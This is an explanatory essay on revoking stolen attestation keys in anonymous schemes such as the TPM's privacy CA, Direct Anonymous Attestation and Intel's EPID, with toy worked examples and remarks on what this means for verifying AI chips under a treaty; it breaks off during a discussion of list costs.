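# Revoking compromised keys in anonymous attestation: EPID, DAA and the choice for AI chip verification

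## Why anonymity makes a stolen attestation key hard to revoke

In remote attestation, a computing device proves to a distant party that it is genuine hardware and reports what software it is running. The device signs its reports with a secret attestation key that its manufacturer has certified. In anonymous attestation, the signature shows that some genuine device made the report, but not which one. The Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip found in many computers, can attest anonymously using Direct Anonymous Attestation (DAA), which Intel extended to create Enhanced Privacy ID (EPID).

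If someone copies an attestation key out of its device, everyone else will want to revoke it, meaning stop accepting its signatures. This is hard because the anonymity that protects honest owners also hides the thief. A treaty that relied on attestation by AI chips would have the same problem, and its drafters would have to decide how much each chip should reveal about itself.

### What an attestation proves, and to whom

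*Enhanced Privacy ID* (Brickell and Li, 2009) explains attestation with the example of an online film service that is about to send a decryption key to a customer's computer. The service wants to know whether the computer will keep the key secret or is really a piece of copying software. The computer sends a measurement, which is a summary of its hardware and software. Anyone can forge a measurement, so the computer signs it, and an attacker without a valid hardware key cannot produce the signature. The service first sends a fresh random number, which the computer includes in what it signs, so that an attacker cannot replay an old attestation.

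Other uses have higher stakes. *RFC 9334* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues), the Internet Engineering Task Force's reference architecture for attestation, describes a power grid that takes commands only from uncompromised machines, and a manufacturer that releases a machine-learning model only to devices that can keep it secret. *Anonymous Revocable Attestation* (Ellison and Farrell, 2006), written in 2002, gives two examples of attesting hardware, including the arms-control sensors planned for the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty.

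Three parties matter besides the device. The issuer, usually the manufacturer, admits devices to the group of genuine ones and certifies their keys. The verifier checks attestations. The revocation manager decides which keys verifiers should stop accepting, and publishes the lists; the issuer may do this job as well. (Birkholz and colleagues split the verifier's work between a party that appraises the attestation and a "relying party" that acts on the result. Most of the cryptographic papers have one verifier do both.)

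### What a thief can do with one key

All of this depends on the attestation key staying inside the device. A highly protected chip has to withstand people who open its package, glitch its power supply or clock, inject faults, or infer secrets from its power consumption. Birkholz and colleagues add that the key must often be protected from the device's own user or owner.

An attacker who extracts the key no longer needs the chip. He can load the key into a program on any computer, have the program report whatever configuration the verifier hopes to see, and sign the report. The signature and credentials will be valid even though the report is false. He can sign a million attestations with the same key, run a thousand simulated chips at once, or hand out copies of the key.

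Some of the damage from a stolen attestation key can remain after the key is revoked. In the film example, the service gives each genuine device its own decryption key. A thief with one extracted attestation key can make repeated requests and collect a decryption key each time. When one of these decryption keys turns up in copying software, the service can cancel it. But Brickell and Li point out that the service cannot cancel the others unless it can tell that the same device requested them all.

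Extraction is also almost the only reason to revoke a hardware key. A stolen laptop still contains a genuine device, so its attestations are as true as before.

### Revocation when every device has a name

In the obvious design, each device has its own key pair and a device certificate, in which the issuer vouches for the device's public key. The device sends this certificate with each signature. The verifier checks the issuer's signature on the certificate, uses the certificate's public key to check the device's signature, and then looks up the certificate's serial number on a list of revoked certificates.

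Revoking an extracted key here means adding one number to the list, without affecting any other device. More importantly, the revocation manager never has to find the secret key. One attestation discovered to be false is enough, because the certificate attached to it contains the number.

Certificates also help verifiers notice that a key has been stolen. If the same key signs from two continents within a minute, or faster than one chip could, it is no longer locked inside one chip. Ellison and Farrell suggest watching for such patterns, but concede that they would not reveal a thief who uses the key exactly as its owner would. They call detecting theft an unsolved problem. Anonymity makes detection harder, because a verifier that cannot tell whether two signatures came from the same key cannot count how often that key signs.

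Certificates reduce privacy because every attestation from a device carries the same public key, so anyone who receives two of them knows that they came from one device. If one of them also reveals the owner, perhaps because the owner was paying for something, then the others can be linked to the owner too.

The other extreme is to put the same secret key in every device, so that nobody can tell any two apart. Camenisch explains in *Better Privacy for Trusted Computing Platforms* that this would never work in practice, because once someone extracts the key from one device, verifiers can no longer distinguish real devices from fakes, and revoking the key would revoke every device. Ellison and Farrell worry that this would tempt vandals, who could disable a whole product line by publishing one key.

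### Why manufacturers gave up the simple answer

The public had already objected to a much cruder identifier. In January 1999 Intel announced that its Pentium III processors would carry a unique serial number that software could read, which it said would make online transactions safer. Junkbusters, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and Privacy International called a boycott because they said the number would let others track people online without their knowledge. Intel had planned to let users turn the number off, but it would have come back on at every restart. According to CNNfn's *Intel reacts to privacy issue* (1999), the company reversed the default on the day of the boycott, so that the number would be off unless users turned it on.

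Intel dropped the number from its next chip, Willamette, in May 2000 but kept it in the Pentium III, as Nextgov's *Intel* (2000) reported. The protest's role in this decision is unclear. The Register (2000) quoted the company as saying the decision had "absolutely nothing to do with privacy concerns", but attributed the reversal partly to customers' fears and partly to software firms' lack of interest.

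The serial number also had a technical fault, because a remote website gets the number from software, which can report a false one. Schneier (1999), in *Intel's Processor ID*, compared it to an identity card that the shopkeeper may not look at, so he has to ask for the number and believe the answer. An attestation key fixes this because a program cannot forge the signature. But the fix also strengthens the privacy objection, because users can no longer fake the number. Schneier did see one good use for processor numbers, a database of stolen chips. He found it hard to believe that computers were dangerous enough to track individually like handguns and cars, but the question is open again for AI chips under a treaty.

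The industry group that specified the TPM, now the Trusted Computing Group, tried to have it both ways. Every TPM has a permanent key pair, the endorsement key. Signing attestations with it would have linked all of an owner's transactions, so the group put an intermediary in between, a "privacy certification authority" or privacy CA. It works like this:

1. The TPM generates a temporary key pair, called an attestation identity key.
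2. It sends the temporary public key to the privacy CA and uses its endorsement key to prove that the request comes from a genuine TPM.
3. The privacy CA looks for the endorsement key on its list of valid ones and, if it is there, issues a certificate for the temporary key.
4. The TPM attests to verifiers with the temporary key, and gets a new one whenever its owner wants a fresh start.

Revocation is still possible in this design because the privacy CA sees each TPM's permanent endorsement key. The CA can remove that key from its list once somebody has found the extracted secret, and it can refuse a TPM that requests suspiciously many certificates.

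The drawbacks all come from the intermediary. It has to certify every new temporary key for a TPM, so it must be constantly online but as secure as an authority that normally works offline. If it colludes with a verifier, or if its records leak, the verifier can identify the TPM. Verifiers also have to trust it to certify only genuine TPMs. Camenisch considered these demands for trust the more serious problem, because it was not clear who would offer such a service.

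Even a well-run privacy CA cannot revoke a device that is anonymous to it. Suppose a verifier catches a temporary key signing false statements. The CA can revoke the device only if it kept a record linking that key to the device's endorsement key, in which case the device was never anonymous to the CA. The summary table in Ellison and Farrell lists anonymity as good if the intermediary is trustworthy, and revocation as good if it is not. Blind signatures, which let the CA certify a key without seeing it, ensure that the CA has no such record and so cannot revoke the device.

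### Group signatures, and the number K = B^f

DAA and EPID remove the intermediary by building on group signatures, which the cryptographers Chaum and van Heyst invented. A group has one public key, and each member has its own private key. Anyone with the public key can check that a member signed but cannot tell which one. In many versions, a group manager holds a special key that opens a signature and reveals the signer. *Short Group Signatures*, by Boneh, Boyen and Shacham, considers uses in cars as well as computers. A car that brakes hard would send a signed warning to the cars around it, and the signature should not reveal to other drivers whose car it is.

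Two ideas explain how a device can prove membership without showing its key. The first is the discrete logarithm. 2 to the power 7 is 128, which leaves a remainder of 13 when divided by 23. Computers can calculate such remainders quickly even when the numbers are hundreds of digits long. Finding the exponent 7 from 2, 13 and 23 is called the discrete logarithm problem, and when the numbers are long enough, no known method solves it in a reasonable time on today's computers.

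The other idea is the zero-knowledge proof, which convinces a verifier that the prover knows a secret without revealing anything else about it. *Direct Anonymous Attestation Explained* (Camenisch, 2007) gives the simplest case, due to Schnorr, in which g and y = g^x are public and the prover's secret is the exponent x.

- The prover picks a random number r and sends t = g^r.
- The verifier answers with a random challenge c.
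- The prover sends back s = r − cx, reduced modulo the size of the group.
- The verifier accepts if g^s · y^c equals t.

In the toy example, g is 2, x is 7, y is 13 and the group has 11 elements. If r is 5, then t is 9. If the challenge is 3, then s is 5 − 21 = −16, which is 6 modulo 11. The check is 2^6 · 13^3, which leaves a remainder of 9, matching t. Someone who does not know x can prepare an answer to one challenge guessed in advance, but not to two, because anyone with valid answers to two different challenges for the same t could compute x. The verifier learns nothing about x because r masks it. If the prover computes the challenge herself, by putting t and a message through a hash function (a public scrambling function whose output she cannot control), the exchange becomes a signature on that message.

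A device in DAA or EPID has a secret number f, which the issuer certifies without seeing it. To sign, the device proves in zero knowledge that it holds the issuer's certificate on some f. It also attaches two public values, a base B and a pseudonym

K = B^f

and proves that the exponent is the same certified f, so that a cheat cannot simply invent K. In the toy group a device with f = 7 shows the pseudonym 13 for base 2, and the pseudonym 2 for base 3. With numbers of realistic size nobody can tell that these two pairs have an exponent in common. (Cryptographers call this the decisional Diffie–Hellman assumption.)

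The choice of base B therefore determines what a verifier can recognise. If the device draws B at random each time, its pseudonym K never repeats. If it uses a named base, computing B from an agreed name such as the verifier's, it shows that verifier the same K on every visit and shows other verifiers a different one. Anyone who has the key f can compute B^f and compare it with K, and DAA uses this check to reject keys that are known to be stolen.

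### Anonymous, linkable, traceable

Brickell and Li (2007), in *Enhanced Privacy ID*, imagine a driving licence with a chip in it. A guest uses it at a restaurant on two consecutive nights to prove that she is of legal age. Her proof is anonymous if the restaurant learns that the licence is valid and the holder is old enough, but not who she is. Her two proofs are linkable if the restaurant can tell that they came from the same licence, even without knowing her name. A proof is traceable if some party, such as the licensing office, can work out whose licence produced it. A proof can be traceable by the office but unlinkable for the restaurant, as with ordinary group signatures that have a manager.

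Suppose the restaurant learns a week later that the first night's proof came from an extracted key. If proofs are traceable, the office can open that proof and put the licence on a list. If proofs are linkable only within the restaurant, the doorman can refuse the pseudonym from then on, but it doesn't help the bar next door, where the same key produces a different K. If proofs are neither traceable nor linkable, the restaurant has a record of the bad proof but cannot tell whether a later guest is using the same key.

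Brickell and Li considered making signatures traceable by giving one party an opening key, which seems like the easy solution. They rejected it because that party could identify any signer without the signer finding out. They wanted users who are not on a revocation list to be sure that nobody can trace them, including the issuer and the revocation manager. They admit that this makes it much harder to revoke a key using only a signature.

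That leaves three options for a treaty on AI chips. First, chips could make unlinkable signatures, with two revocation lists that work without identifying any honest chip. One list contains extracted keys that somebody has found. The other deals with keys that nobody has found by listing suspect signatures, which every signer must prove it did not make. Second, chips could show pseudonyms that a verifier recognises within agreed limits, or stay anonymous until some party uses a power to identify them under set conditions. Third, each chip could identify itself every time with a device certificate, so a verifier could again check for revocation by looking up a serial number.

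## Revoking a key that has been found: Direct Anonymous Attestation in the TPM

Ernie Brickell, Jan Camenisch and Liqun Chen published Direct Anonymous Attestation (DAA) in 2004, and the Trusted Computing Group included it in version 1.2 of the TPM specification as an alternative to the privacy CA. DAA has no opening key, so no party can work out from a signature which device made it. Revocation relies on a simple test that a verifier can run once somebody has found the stolen key. The test is exact and requires nothing from the signer, but it can't be run while the thief keeps the key secret.

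### How a device joins the group

A TPM has little computing power, so DAA gives much of the work to the host (the rest of the computer and its software). The TPM keeps the secret f and takes part in every signature, because the verifier trusts only the TPM. The host handles the steps that protect the owner's privacy, since it could destroy that privacy anyway by adding an identifier to every message.

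Camenisch describes enrolment in the original scheme roughly as follows (simplified to treat f as one number, whereas the real scheme splits it into two 104-bit halves).

1. The TPM picks a random f. It sends the issuer a pseudonym N, which is a base derived from the issuer's name, raised to the power f.
2. The issuer tests N against the list of stolen keys. It also checks whether this TPM has already enrolled under too many different pseudonyms.
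3. The TPM sends U = R^f · S^v′ modulo n. The numbers R, S and n belong to the issuer's public key, and v′ is a random number that masks f. The TPM proves in zero knowledge that it knows f and v′, and that U and N contain the same f.
4. The issuer encrypts a random number to the TPM's permanent endorsement key. The TPM decrypts it and returns a hash of that number and U, which shows that U came from a genuine TPM.
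5. The issuer picks a prime e and a random v″, and computes A = (Z / (U · S^v″))^(1/e) modulo n, where Z is another part of its public key. It sends back A, e and v″, with a proof that it computed A correctly.

If v is the sum of v′ and v″, these numbers satisfy

A^e · R^f · S^v = Z (modulo n).

Anyone who knows the two prime factors of n can easily take an e-th root modulo n, but as far as anyone knows, doing so without them is infeasible on an ordinary computer. Only the issuer knows the factors, so A, e and v amount to the issuer's signature on f. This signature is the device's credential. The issuer has certified f without seeing it, because v′ masks f in U, and recovering f from N would require solving the discrete logarithm problem.

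The issuer's proof in the last step protects the owner's anonymity. Without it, a dishonest issuer could choose an A with an unusual mathematical property that the disguise described below would not hide, and then recognise the device by that property.

### How a device signs

The verifier sends a fresh random number and specifies whether it wants a random base or a named one. The TPM computes K = B^f. The host disguises the credential by multiplying A by a random power of S and adjusting v to match, so that no verifier sees the same A twice. The TPM and the host then jointly produce the zero-knowledge proof that they hold a credential and that K was computed from the certified f. The proof also serves as a signature on a message, such as a new attestation identity key that the TPM will use to sign its measurements.

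### From RSA to elliptic curves

The original scheme requires a lot of computation for a small chip because it uses RSA arithmetic, with a 2,048-bit modulus in Camenisch's example. The sizes he gives add up to about 1.2 kilobytes per signature. The 2010 patent application *Direct anonymous attestation scheme with outsourcing capability* also notes the scheme's long keys and large signatures.

TPM 2.0, whose 2014 specification supports several DAA schemes, uses elliptic curves, where numbers of a few hundred bits give comparable security. (Researchers later found flaws in the interface between the chip and these schemes.) Hewlett Packard's *Revocation for direct anonymous attestation*, a patent, sets out a scheme of this general type. The issuer has two secret numbers, x and y, and publishes g, X = g^x and Y = g^y. The device sends F = g^f, and the issuer returns a credential of three numbers:

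a, b = a^y, c = a^(x + xyf).

The issuer chooses a random r and sets a = g^r, so it can compute c as a^x · F^(rxy) without knowing f.

The verifier must check these exponents without knowing them either. It uses a pairing, a function of two curve points that satisfies pair(P^s, Q^t) = pair(P, Q)^(st). For example, if pair(Y, a) equals pair(g, b), then b must be a^y. The check on c involves f, so the signer proves in zero knowledge that the check holds. Before each signature, the device raises a, b and c to fresh random powers so that the credential looks new.

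The verifier must also reject any credential in which every number is 1, because the equations then hold for any f. Without this check, anyone could forge signatures using a new f each time, and no list of stolen keys would catch them. The International Organization for Standardization adopted a DAA scheme with this flaw.

A TPM 2.0 chip does only the few exponentiations that involve f and leaves the rest, including the pairings, to the host and the verifier. In *A Pairing-Based DAA Scheme Further Reducing TPM Resources*, Brickell and Li (2010) reported a scheme about five times more efficient for the TPM than a recent scheme by Chen. Revocation works the same way in both generations of TPM, because both produce a B and a K = B^f.

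### Testing a signature against stolen keys

If someone finds an extracted key, perhaps in copying software, the revocation manager adds it to the private-key revocation list. A verifier then computes B^f′ for every f′ on the list and rejects the signature if any result equals K.

In the earlier toy group, which has 11 elements and uses remainders modulo 23, a device with f = 7 and base 3 shows K = 3^7 = 2187, which leaves a remainder of 2. If the list contains 5 and 7, the verifier first computes 3^5 = 243, which leaves 13 and doesn't match. It then computes 3^7, gets 2, and rejects the signature. The device signs as usual and doesn't need to have seen the list.

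An honest device never fails this test by accident, because different secrets always give different values of K under the same base. When the base is random, the signer chooses B, but this doesn't help a thief. Every base in the group except 1 distinguishes the secrets equally well, and with a base of 1 his K would match every entry on the list.

The verifier's work grows with the list, since each signature requires one exponentiation per stolen key. Camenisch expected the list to be short, and pointed out that the exponents are only about 200 bits long and that verifiers can check many of them in a batch. With a named base, a verifier can compute B^f′ for the whole list once and then look up each K that arrives. With random bases, it has to recompute these values for every signature.

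Camenisch also observed that nobody has to vouch for the list, because whoever finds a stolen key f can publish it with its credential, and anyone can check that the credential is an issuer's valid signature on f. But anyone who reads the new list could then sign with the stolen key, and verifiers still using an older list would accept those signatures. It seems safer to publish f alone. Benoy (2011), in *Direct Anonymous Attestation*, a presentation from the US National Security Agency, notes that a secret key cannot be used to sign without its credential. Without credentials to check, people could list invented keys, which would shut out no one, although thousands of them would slow verifiers down.

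Benoy describes a subtler problem with publishing keys. Suppose Alice loses control of her key, and Eve gets it before the revocation list has reached everyone and enrols as a new member with the same f. Eve's signatures now link to Alice's. Because this could happen, Alice can disown any signature made after her key went on the list, including her own. This scenario assumes that new members can choose their own secrets. An intact TPM generates f internally, so Eve would also need a TPM she had already broken and an issuer whose list was out of date.

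### Listing a key exposes its past

The test also works on old signatures. Anyone who has kept a log of attestations can take a newly listed f, compute B^f for each stored B, and identify every signature in the log that the key made, even those made under random bases. Listing a key therefore makes it possible to link signatures that were unlinkable when the device made them.

This can be useful. For example, once the film service has f, it can find every logged request made with that key and cancel the decryption keys the thief collected.

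But the log also contains the owner's attestations from before the theft, and the test cannot distinguish them from the thief's. Brickell and Li treat this loss of privacy as something that corrupted users bring on themselves by revealing their keys, and leave it out of their formal model for simplicity. That seems hasty, because the owner of a stolen key may have done nothing more than lend out her laptop.

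The issuer can learn more than other parties because it received N, together with the public half of the endorsement key, when the device enrolled. Once it has f, it can recompute N, look up the device, and trace all these signatures to one chip. An investigator would want this to learn which chip somebody broke open, but an owner who had relied on the anonymity of her past attestations would presumably object.

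### Random bases and named bases

Under a random base, a verifier can test for listed keys but learns nothing else. Under a named base, it also recognises a returning device, so it can spot a stolen key that nobody has found. Suppose a thief runs a thousand simulated chips on one extracted key, and each attests to the same verifier once a day. With a named base, the verifier sees one pseudonym a thousand times a day, where an honest chip would appear once, but with random bases it sees only a thousand unrelated values of K. Even with a named base, the thief can escape notice by spreading the simulated chips across a thousand verifiers with different names, since each will see his pseudonym only once a day.

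How long a name should last is a matter of judgement. Ge and Tate, in *A Direct Anonymous Attestation Scheme for Embedded Devices*, suggest combining the server's name with the date, so that a device's attestations to one server can be linked within a day but not across days. Camenisch lets each verifier decide, as part of its risk management, how long the period should be and how many signatures should arouse suspicion. *Scrappy* (2023) similarly limits how often a device can act by building a verifier-supplied time period into the pseudonym.

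A verifier can ban a suspicious pseudonym without knowing f, but the ban works only for pseudonyms made with that verifier's name. Suppose one verifier's name gives the base 2 and another's gives the base 3. The device with f = 7 shows 13 to the first verifier and 2 to the second. The first verifier bans 13 and passes the ban on. If the second verifier applies it, it will turn away the innocent device with f = 5, because 3^5 also leaves a remainder of 13, and still admit the device with f = 7. In a group of realistic size, the imported ban would almost certainly match no device. Translating the pseudonym from one base to the other would require f.

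A verifier that changes its own name loses its bans for the same reason. If the name includes the date, a key whose pseudonym was banned on Monday has a different pseudonym on Tuesday. Changing the name daily improves privacy, but it also lets the thief use the key again each day. Verifiers could agree on one permanent name and share their bans, but then they could also pool their records of what each device did. Brickell and Li report that privacy advocates disliked named bases even when each verifier had its own.

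Camenisch proposed having a separate service count how often a device asks to attest. The device shows this checking service its pseudonym under a long-lived name. If the device has not appeared too often, the service issues it a single-use credential that is tied to the TPM and contains a serial number the service cannot see. The device then attests to the verifier using a random base and reveals the serial number, which stops it from using the credential again. The checking service can count how often each pseudonym asks for credentials but cannot see what the device does with them, and the verifier cannot link one visit to the next. A thief can use a stolen key until someone finds it, but only up to the limit.

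### Keys that the list cannot reach

A thief has good reason not to publish f. If he keeps it in his own software and uses it under random bases, verifiers have nothing to put on a revocation list, and DAA cannot revoke the key. Hewlett Packard's patent describes the same limitation in the original scheme, where revocation works only once someone has revealed the secret, "but it might never happen".

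The issuer cannot help either. It may learn a year after enrolment that somebody has broken a chip, for instance because an inspector finds its package cut open. It knows the chip's endorsement key, N and U, but it never saw f. As Ge and Tate note, an issuer can refuse new credentials to a TPM whose endorsement key has been revoked. But the credential the thief already has stays valid.

The issuer cannot revoke the key simply by giving N to the verifiers. N and K are powers of different bases, and under the decisional Diffie–Hellman assumption nobody without f can tell that they have the same exponent. If verifiers could tell, the issuer could also trace every honest device in the group, using the N it has on file for each.

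### Changing the group key

In 2010 Chen and Jiangtao Li surveyed ways of revoking DAA keys. *Remote Credential Management with Mutual Attestation for Trusted Execution Environments* (Shepherd, Akram and Markantonakis, 2018) summarises the survey as a choice between two approaches. In verifier-local revocation, the verifier checks signatures against a list, as it does with stolen keys. In re-keying, the issuer regularly changes its public key and lets only devices in good standing update their credentials to match.

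Hewlett Packard's patent works out re-keying in detail. In the elliptic-curve scheme it can go like this:

- The issuer replaces its secret x with a new x″ and computes β = x″/x.
- It publishes X^β in place of X.
- For each device in good standing, it replaces c with c^β, and the device fetches the new value. Its f, a and b stay as they were.

In the toy group, an issuer that changes x from 3 to 5 needs β = 9, because 3 × 9 = 27, which is 5 modulo 11. With g = 2, the public X changes from 2^3 = 8 to 2^5 = 32, which is 9 modulo 23. A device whose c was 2 receives 2^9 = 512, which is 6 modulo 23. A revoked device still has c = 2, so its signatures fail against the new public key. Both values of X are public, but computing β from them is again a discrete logarithm problem.

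In the RSA scheme, the issuer chooses a new Z and recomputes each device's A from the values it stored at enrolment. Neither version makes devices enrol again, which matters for a large group because the security argument for RSA enrolment holds only if the issuer deals with a few devices at a time (Camenisch suggests 20 to 30).

Re-keying can revoke the chip that the inspector found, because the issuer knows which credential belongs to that chip and can stop updating it. Nobody has to find f, and since f never becomes public, the owner's past attestations stay unlinkable. Signing and verifying take no extra work. The patent contrasts this with EPID, where each signer has to prove that it is not on the revocation list, so signatures grow with the list.

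To shut out one chip in a group of a million by re-keying, the issuer has to update the other 999,999. An honest chip that has been offline is also shut out until it fetches its update, and every verifier needs the new public key. If the issuer re-keys every three months, a stolen key may keep working for most of that time after the issuer learns of the theft. Re-keying daily would shorten this delay to a day at most, but every chip would then need a daily connection to the issuer or to somebody passing on its updates.

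Under the patent's scheme, the issuer can post all the new credentials on a public list, because nobody can trace a signature back to a credential. But if a thief has copied a key and the issuer hasn't noticed, the thief can download the update as easily as the owner can. The issuer can optionally encrypt each update to the TPM's endorsement key, which would stop a thief who had extracted f but not the endorsement key, though someone who can extract one secret from a chip may well be able to extract both.

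Some systems routinely let keys expire. *Trollthrottle* (2020), a scheme to make fake grassroots campaigns online more expensive, uses short-lived DAA keys that the issuer renews without any action by the user. This design is meant for a user who forgets her password and has to identify herself again. She cannot revoke a key she can no longer access, so the issuer stops renewing it.

Under any such schedule, the issuer still has to know which device to leave out. It can identify the device if an inspector has the opened chip, but not if the only evidence is a false attestation in a verifier's log, because the signature can't be traced to the credential or the endorsement key. The verifier can then hand over only the signature, and Brickell and Li designed EPID so that the signature would be enough to revoke the key that made it.

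## Revoking a key nobody has found: signature lists in Intel's EPID

EPID keeps DAA's list of stolen keys and adds a list of suspect signatures. Once the revocation manager has listed a signature, every device that attests must prove that the signature was not made with its own key. Honest devices can still attest, while anyone using the stolen key is locked out because they cannot give this proof. Brickell and Li, both at Intel, published the first version in 2007, using the same RSA arithmetic as the original DAA. In 2010 they published a smaller and faster version that uses elliptic curves. *Lattice EPID with Efficient Revocation* (Jeudy and Sanders, 2026) reports that EPID is now in billions of chips.

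### A thief who never publishes the key

Brickell and Li, in *Enhanced Privacy ID from Bilinear Pairing for Hardware Authentication and Attestation* (2010), argue from the example of the film service and a thief who uses one extracted attestation key to collect decryption keys. The revocation manager could list the attestation key if the thief posted it on the internet, but he keeps it secret and distributes a film-copying program that contains one of the decryption keys.

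Investigators who find the program can extract the decryption key from it. The service's records show which attestation it sent that decryption key in response to, so the investigators have one signature made with the stolen attestation key. Under DAA with random bases, they could not use this signature to revoke the attestation key. Under EPID, the revocation manager lists the signature, and every verifier that uses the list then rejects the stolen key. If the thief was running a thousand simulated chips on that key, all of them fail the next time they attest.

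The example works only if the service hands out a different decryption key for each request and stores the signature that came with that request. If all customers shared one decryption key, the service could not trace the copying program to a particular signature.

### Why nobody can open a signature

Brickell and Li rejected an opening key, which would make revocation much simpler, because its holder could trace any signer in secret. In EPID, the only way to trace a device whose key is still secret is to put one of its signatures on the revocation list. The device receives the list before it signs, so it finds its own signature there and can warn its owner.

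Signature lists still give the manager some power to trace people. If the manager lists a signature that an honest device made on Monday, the device will refuse to attest on Tuesday, and a verifier that sees the refusal can guess that the device made Monday's signature. In the 2007 protocol, a refusal by a revoked member looks the same as one by somebody who never joined the group, but this gives little protection if the verifier has other reasons to think the device is genuine. EPID doesn't stop the manager from searching this way, though the manager can't hide the search from the device.

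The thief can also read the list, see that his key has been detected, and switch to another if he has one. An investigator with an opening key could watch him for months without his knowledge. Brickell and Li were protecting the owners of ordinary computers, who vastly outnumber thieves, and for them the choice seems right. It is less obviously right where the main worry is a few well-funded cheats.

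### Proving that a signature is somebody else's

Each entry on the signature revocation list is a pair (Bi, Ki), the base and pseudonym from a suspect signature. The verifier sends the device this list, signed by the revocation manager, along with a fresh random number. The device first checks privately whether its own f satisfies Bi^f = Ki for any entry, and stops if it does. Otherwise it must convince the verifier that Bi^f differs from Ki for every entry. In Intel's patent *Apparatus and method for enhanced revocation of direct proof*, a component called "denial of group signature logic" performs this step.

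Jeudy and Sanders explain why a device cannot simply send Bi^f, prove that it contains the right f, and let the verifier compare it with Ki. The list entry would then act as a named base, and anyone could link the device's signatures. If the list contains the pair (3, 2), for example, a device with f = 5 would send 3^5, which is 13 modulo 23, with every attestation.

The 2007 scheme avoids this by disguising the entry first. For each pair on the list, the device picks a fresh random number x and computes

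U = Bi^x, V = Ki^x, W = U^f.

It sends U, V and W to the verifier, with a proof that U and V contain the same x and that W contains the same f as the pseudonym K in the signature it is making. The verifier checks the proof and then checks that V and W differ.

If fi is the secret that made the listed signature, then Ki = Bi^fi, so V is Bi^(x·fi) and W is Bi^(x·f). Unless x is 0, these are equal exactly when f = fi. Choosing x = 0 doesn't help a thief, because U, V and W would all be 1 and the verifier would reject him.

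In the toy group, the pair (3, 2) comes from the device with f = 7. Suppose a signer picks x = 4. Then U = 3^4 = 81, which is 12 modulo 23, and V = 2^4 = 16.

- An honest device with f = 5 computes W = 12^5, which leaves 18. This differs from 16, so the device passes.
- The revoked device with f = 7 computes W = 12^7, which leaves 16, and fails.

The accompanying proof has to stop the thief from simply sending 18. It extends Schnorr's method to four claims at once. Say the honest device is signing with base 2, so that its pseudonym is 2^5 = 32, which leaves 9. It picks two more random numbers, 2 to mask x and 3 to mask f, and sends 3^2 = 9, 2^2 = 4, 12^3 (which leaves 3) and 2^3 = 8. If the challenge is 2, its answer for x is 2 + 2·4 = 10, and its answer for f is 3 + 2·5 = 13, which is 2 modulo 11. The verifier can now check each claim without learning x or f:

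| The device's claim | The verifier's check | Remainder on both sides |
|---|---|---|
| 3^x = 12 | 3^10 = 9 · 12^2 | 8 |
| 2^x = 16 | 2^10 = 4 · 16^2 | 12 |
| 12^f = 18 | 12^2 = 3 · 18^2 | 6 |
| 2^f = 9 | 2^2 = 8 · 9^2 | 4 |

The last two rows use the same answer for f, which stops a thief from putting his real secret in the pseudonym and a different one in W. He can't put that other secret in both places either, because the rest of the signature proves that the issuer certified the f in the pseudonym.

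### What the proof gives away

Each attestation uses a new x, so the three numbers change every time. If the honest device picks x = 2 in its next attestation, it sends 9, 4 and 8 instead of 12, 16 and 18. With realistically large numbers, nobody can tell that the same f produced both triples.

Brickell and Li claim that, under the decisional Diffie–Hellman assumption, the verifier learns nothing useful beyond the fact that the device isn't on the list. The protocol is not zero-knowledge in general, because a verifier that doesn't know f cannot produce the correct W. But under this assumption the verifier cannot distinguish the correct W from a random number, so it could have made up a triple that looks just as good.

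This argument holds only if the secret behind each listed pair is either random or already known to the verifier. It fails if someone can put a specially made pair on the list. Suppose a dishonest verifier has an old signature from the device with f = 5, containing the pair (3, 13). The verifier multiplies 13 by 3, which gives 39, or 16 modulo 23, and gets the pair (3, 16) onto the list. The secret behind this pair is f + 1 = 6.

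The device checks that 3^5 isn't 16 and signs as usual. With x = 4 it sends U = 12, V = 16^4 (which leaves 9) and W = 18. V and W differ, so the device passes. But the verifier can also multiply U by W to get 216, which also leaves 9. In a realistic group, U·W would equal V only for the device that made the old signature, so the verifier has recognised the device. The owner gets no warning because the device is not revoked.

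To prevent this, the revocation manager must require a complete and valid signature for every entry. The verifier in the example cannot produce one for the secret 6, because it doesn't know f. If people don't fully trust the manager, Brickell and Li have it publish the signature behind each entry so that verifiers can check the list themselves. But this doesn't protect an owner from a cheating verifier, so it seems that her device would have to check the signatures too, which would add to its work.

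The 2010 scheme can instead use a proof by Camenisch and Shoup that is fully zero-knowledge. In effect, the device divides Bi^f by Ki and raises the result to a random power. This gives 1 if the device made the listed signature, and otherwise a random number that reveals nothing. The 2010 paper's definition of anonymity still assumes that the list contains real signatures. Jeudy and Sanders use a stricter definition that Sanders and Traoré proposed in 2021, which allows for malicious lists.

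### Revoking a chip that the issuer can identify

DAA could revoke the chip whose package an inspector found cut open only if the issuer re-keyed the group. The 2007 version of EPID has a third list for this case. If the issuer learns that somebody has compromised a device, it sends the revocation manager the pseudonym N that the device gave when it enrolled. Every signer must then prove that its own f did not produce N.

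The proof is the same as the one above but takes less computation, because every entry on this list has the same base. The device needs only one x, one U and one W for the whole list, and one V for each entry. Brickell and Li count about two exponentiations per entry, compared with six for each listed signature. As in DAA, the issuer can't use N to trace anyone secretly.

The 2010 scheme has no such list. A joining device sends the issuer only a commitment to f, a number computed from f and a second random secret. Any f could have produced that number, so the issuer has no record that would identify the key later. If the issuer finds the opened chip, it cannot revoke the key until somebody discovers the key or a signature made with it.

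An issuer can regain this power quite easily. Jeudy and Sanders point out that a group manager can collect what it needs from each device at registration and put it on the signature list if it later decides to revoke the device. For example, each chip could make one signature in the factory, and the issuer could store it under the chip's serial number. The chip's later attestations would stay anonymous unless the issuer listed that signature, in which case the chip would detect the listing.

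### Old signatures and new lists

Verifiers can test their stored signatures against a newly found key, but not against a newly listed signature. Suppose the list has 40 signatures on Monday, and a device attests that day by proving that it made none of them. If the manager adds a 41st on Wednesday, Monday's proof does not cover it, and only the device could supply one that does.

Listing a signature therefore stops the thief from collecting more decryption keys from the film service, but it doesn't reveal which ones he already has. The service could cancel every decryption key it issued before Wednesday and ask for new attestations. The thief would fail, but every other customer would have to attest again.

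The same limitation protects an honest owner whose key is stolen. If the manager lists a signature made with the stolen key, the owner's other past attestations stay unlinkable, whereas listing the key itself would make them linkable. Brickell and Li intended this linkability as a penalty for the revoked device.

Verifiers also have to keep their lists current. The verifier chooses which list to send, and the device's proof covers only the signatures on that list. If a verifier sends last month's list, it will accept a key that the manager revoked this month.

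### What a long list costs

Without any revocation, the 2010 scheme needs little storage and computation. At the 128-bit security level, the private key is 129 bytes and a signature is 257 bytes, compared with 670 and 2,800 bytes in the 2007 scheme. Signing takes four exponentiations, and verifying takes three exponentiations and one pairing.

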